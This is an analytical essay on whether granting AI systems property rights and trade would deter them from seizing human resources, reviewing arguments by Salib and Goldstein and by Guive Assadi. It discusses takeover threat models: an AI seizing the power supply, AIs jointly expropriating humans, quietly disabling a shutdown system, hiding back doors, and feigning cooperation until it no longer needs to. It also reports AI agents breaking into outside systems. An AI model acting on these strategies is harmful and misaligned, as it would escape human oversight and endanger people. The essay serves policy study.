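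Alice can't take Betty's house, but an AI might be strong enough to take what humans live on. Such an AI would compare the value of their work with what it could produce from the resources they use. Suppose a technician saves the AI computing time worth 10 and lives on energy and land that the AI could use to produce 4. The AI gains 6 by keeping the technician. As the AI improves, it gets more out of its chips and also out of energy and land, so the computing time saved might not remain worth more than what the AI could produce with the technician's resources. Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy is what limits the AI, it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a more capable AI would remove that limit, perhaps by building fusion reactors.

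They also think trade avoids the trap in which a strong side attacks a rising one, because both sides gain from it. In the power grid example, humans would keep the peace if trade brought them a little over 0.1 across the two years. An AI that can invent vaccines could probably offer that much. But most of the gains may come next year, when the AI is stronger and can bargain for most of them, so humans would have to believe they would still get their share.

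The evidence from human societies is somewhat encouraging. Salib and Goldstein cite research in which Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims had less religious conflict, and an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But in none of these cases could one side cheaply replace everything the other side did.

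### Rights that help the AI outgrow the deal

An AI with property could buy computers, weapons and influence until it was strong enough to win a war with few losses. Salib and Goldstein admit that, in that case, rights would have postponed a conflict and made it worse for humans. They still think rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, since in their model an AI without rights attacks anyway.

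Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, and would deny AIs any general right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. AIs would not be allowed to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. They might have to log how they use their computing power and give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much it helped the AI to gain power, because the breach may not have harmed anybody yet.

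These duties serve the same purpose as the limit in the power grid example, where an AI gains by leaving humans with a 0.4 chance of winning, so an AI has a reason to accept them willingly. But it would want something in return for giving up its privacy, because a regulator with a copy of its weights can study it for weaknesses, or run the copy and make it work without pay.

Humans could also try to keep an AI's losses from conquest high. Salib and Goldstein suggest investing in a way to shut down dangerous AIs that works at least some of the time, or in a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips after a takeover. With the numbers above, peace holds if such a system adds a little over 0.1 to the AI's cost of fighting next year. The system must survive until then, though it need not defeat the AI, and an AI that could quietly disable it would have a good reason to do so.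 A false alarm would also do great harm to everyone.

### Why AIs might respect property even without trade

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi thinks human property could be safe even when nobody wants to buy human work. In his view, AIs that own property would need secure property rights to deal with each other. If a group of them took everything humans own, each would have to wonder whether it was next. Others would work and invest less, so there would be less to buy.

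Assadi's example is Alaska, whose total wealth is about $1 trillion, not counting federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take that wealth, and would easily win a civil war. Some Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the other states don't take it mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, requisitioned farmers' crops and banned private trade. The economy did so badly that Lenin retreated from these policies within a few years.

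The Russian case shows what happens when a government threatens almost everyone's property, but it is less informative about taking from a single group. Suppose there are 100 units of property, of which humans own 10 and ten AIs own 9 each. If the AIs seize the human share and split it equally, each ends up with 10. An AI that cares about its expected holdings would refuse to join only if the seizure gave it more than a 10% chance of later losing everything itself, or if the economy shrank by more than 10%. If humans owned half of the total, each AI would go from 5 to 10, and the risk of losing everything would have to be above 50%.

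So the fear of being next protects humans best when humans own little, as Alaska does within the United States. While humans own 99% of everything, as in Christiano's example, they have to rely on being stronger than AIs. The dangerous period is when AIs have become strong enough to win but humans still own most property. Letting AIs earn property as their power grows would shorten that period.

### Three rules AIs might prefer

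Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs can easily switch to a different rule about who may own things. He considers three such rules.

| Who could own property | When AIs might adopt the rule | Assadi's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single superintelligent AI | One AI races far ahead of everybody | This is unlikely, because progress will be gradual |
| Only those with superhuman skill at coordinating | AIs can act together almost perfectly | They would still have secrets and commitment problems |
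| Only AIs | AIs see themselves as one side and humans as the other | Mixed groups are as likely, unless humans deny AIs rights |

Assadi argues that being smarter doesn't remove the reasons bargains fail. Two AIs trying to coordinate could show each other their weights, but neural networks are opaque even to themselves. They could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI built to enforce an agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it. He adds that people and firms with very different skills usually respect each other's property. For example, Amazon doesn't take ice cream from a man who sells it on the beach, even though it is far better at organising than he is.

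But Amazon and the ice cream seller are both subject to a state stronger than either of them. AIs would also need to agree only once, on a single seizure, rather than coordinate perfectly on everything, and copies of one model might find that easy. Salib and Goldstein warn that their own argument could also fail if AIs could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves.

A rule that only AIs can own things is harder to answer because it is simple and everybody can tell who is on which side of it. An AI that took part in such a seizure could reason that it would never be on the wrong side, so the added risk in the calculation above would be close to zero. Assadi replies that most natural dividing lines between groups never lead to war, and that future conflicts might be between mixed groups of humans and AIs. He thinks denying AIs any rights would make the line between them and humans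 much more prominent, and he compares this to slave revolts that ended in the killing of free people. On that view, state laws that exclude every AI system from legal personhood increase the risk to humans by making this line more prominent.

His argument and that of Salib and Goldstein protect humans in different situations.

| | AIs still buy human work | AIs no longer need human work |
| --- | --- | --- |
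| Many AIs that are wary of each other | Both arguments apply | Only Assadi's applies |
| AIs that act as one | Only Salib and Goldstein's applies, while war is still costly for the AIs | Neither applies |

### Whether progress will be gradual enough

Assadi's argument depends on AIs gaining power slowly enough to become part of the human economy first. The main threat to this is a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve AI software, which then improves itself further. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Each round of improvement leads to a larger one if r is above 1, and the process dies out if r is below 1.

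Based on very noisy estimates, he puts the chance that r has recently been above 1 at perhaps 50%. But AI companies were also adding chips and data at the time. An explosion would happen too fast for anyone to build many new chips, and AIs would have to generate their own data, which works for chess but not for geography. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5–10%, which is low but still a lot for an event in which humans could lose everything.

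His picture of what AIs can do is already out of date. In a post last edited in January 2026, he wrote that the smartest AIs struggled to book a flight. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and an Australian government portal. Salib and Goldstein also think recent models suggest progress is speeding up. They cite OpenAI's Sam Altman, who predicted human-level AI before 2029, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who gave it a 50% chance by 2030. However, thousands of AI researchers in a survey gave it a 50% chance only by 2047.

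Assadi's argument fails only if one AI, or one group of AIs, can ignore all the others, so fast progress alone doesn't refute it. There is no clear sign of that yet. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between rival companies' models, the more capable one didn't always do better. The more serious problem is that AIs were supposed to acquire property while they were still weak. US law still doesn't let them own anything, so they are becoming more capable without gaining a stake in the system.

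### Treaties between unequal peoples

History gives some idea of how often strong peoples keep their promises to weaker ones. According to Assadi, conquerors rarely took everything. The British didn't confiscate all property in India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, and even the Mongols and the conquistadors left the people they conquered with some property. But this is a low standard, because people who keep some of their land under foreign rule have still lost control of the rest.

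The Cherokees are a closer comparison, because they had treaties with the United States government, but Andrew Jackson's administration took their land and sent them to Oklahoma anyway. Assadi blames racist ideology and a government without enough police to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He thinks the decision was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes then found it hard to take American offers seriously, which made later wars worse.

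This case counts against his theory more than he allows. The bad consequences he lists came from dealings with other tribes. He mentions no loss of confidence among American landowners, who apparently didn't expect to lose their own land. A society can evidently take the property of outsiders while its own members feel secure. The settlers are also a warning, because an AI that meant to keep its promises to humans might be unable to stop other AIs from breaking them.

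Assadi's clearest example of a total expropriation that benefited the expropriators is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where Europeans killed many of the inhabitants in a short war and moved the rest to a penal colony. He says there were no Tasmanian authorities for the Europeans to negotiate with. He concludes that expropriation is most likely when a sharply separate and very powerful society suddenly meets a weaker one. Humans will at least have governments that can negotiate with AIs, and the AIs will understand human language.

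### Losing property by lawful means

Humans could also lose most of what they have without anyone breaking a law. If human wealth grew by 3% a year and AI wealth by 10%, AIs that started with 1% of the total would own half of it after about 70 years. They could then outbid humans for land, energy and clean water. The sales would be voluntary, so no AI would have a reason to fear that its own property would be seized next.

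Taxes could erode human wealth faster. A yearly tax of 2% on wealth, with no income to offset it, would halve a family's holdings in about 34 years, and AIs with political influence could design one that fell mainly on owners who don't work. Salib and Goldstein discuss the opposite case, in which humans tax AIs. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants often can't vote, yet few governments tax them to the point of ruin, because that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. The same incentive would protect humans only as long as AIs gained from dealing with them.

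Even a friendly policy can leave a weaker group with much less land. According to Assadi, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming partly because they would then need far less land, and it would be easy to take most of their land without harming them. An AI could likewise offer humans a comfortable life on a small part of the Earth, and many people might accept.

A constitution could slow this down with an inalienability rule, which would make some human holdings impossible to sell or tax. For example, humans might keep enough land, water and energy to live on, even if they lost the rest of their wealth. But the rule would last only as long as those in power chose to keep it.

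### Making a deal credible before the shift

Salib and Goldstein propose that humans grant AIs rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Humans could force weak AIs to work for them, so granting rights at that stage gives up a real advantage and shows that humans intend to cooperate. Both sides could then build trust through many small contracts. Granting rights only once an AI could fight would look more like a delaying tactic.

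They also reassure readers that early rights would be easy to override if AIs did something frightening. But an AI can follow the same reasoning, and the easier it is for humans to take its rights away, the less those rights are worth to it. Humans could reduce the problem by deciding in advance what would justify taking rights away, and by taking them only from the AIs responsible. An AI would then know that it could keep its property by behaving well, even if another AI didn't.

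Assadi expects property rights to make AIs more trustworthy. If an AI could keep its wages, a company could recover its training costs only by building an AI that wanted to repay them, so companies would have a commercial reason to solve alignment. This may help, but an AI with other goals could make the same payments for years until it no longer had to, and the company could not tell the difference from the payments alone.

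The safest promise is one the AI has already carried out. In the power grid example, humans attack because this year's output and the 0.4 they can count on next year add up to 0.1 less than they could win by fighting. If the AI used its own savings to give them a little more than 0.1 this year, they would prefer peace. The AI would get almost 0.5, compared with 0.3 in a war. The gift would have to be something the AI couldn't easily take back, such as a cure that human doctors can make themselves.
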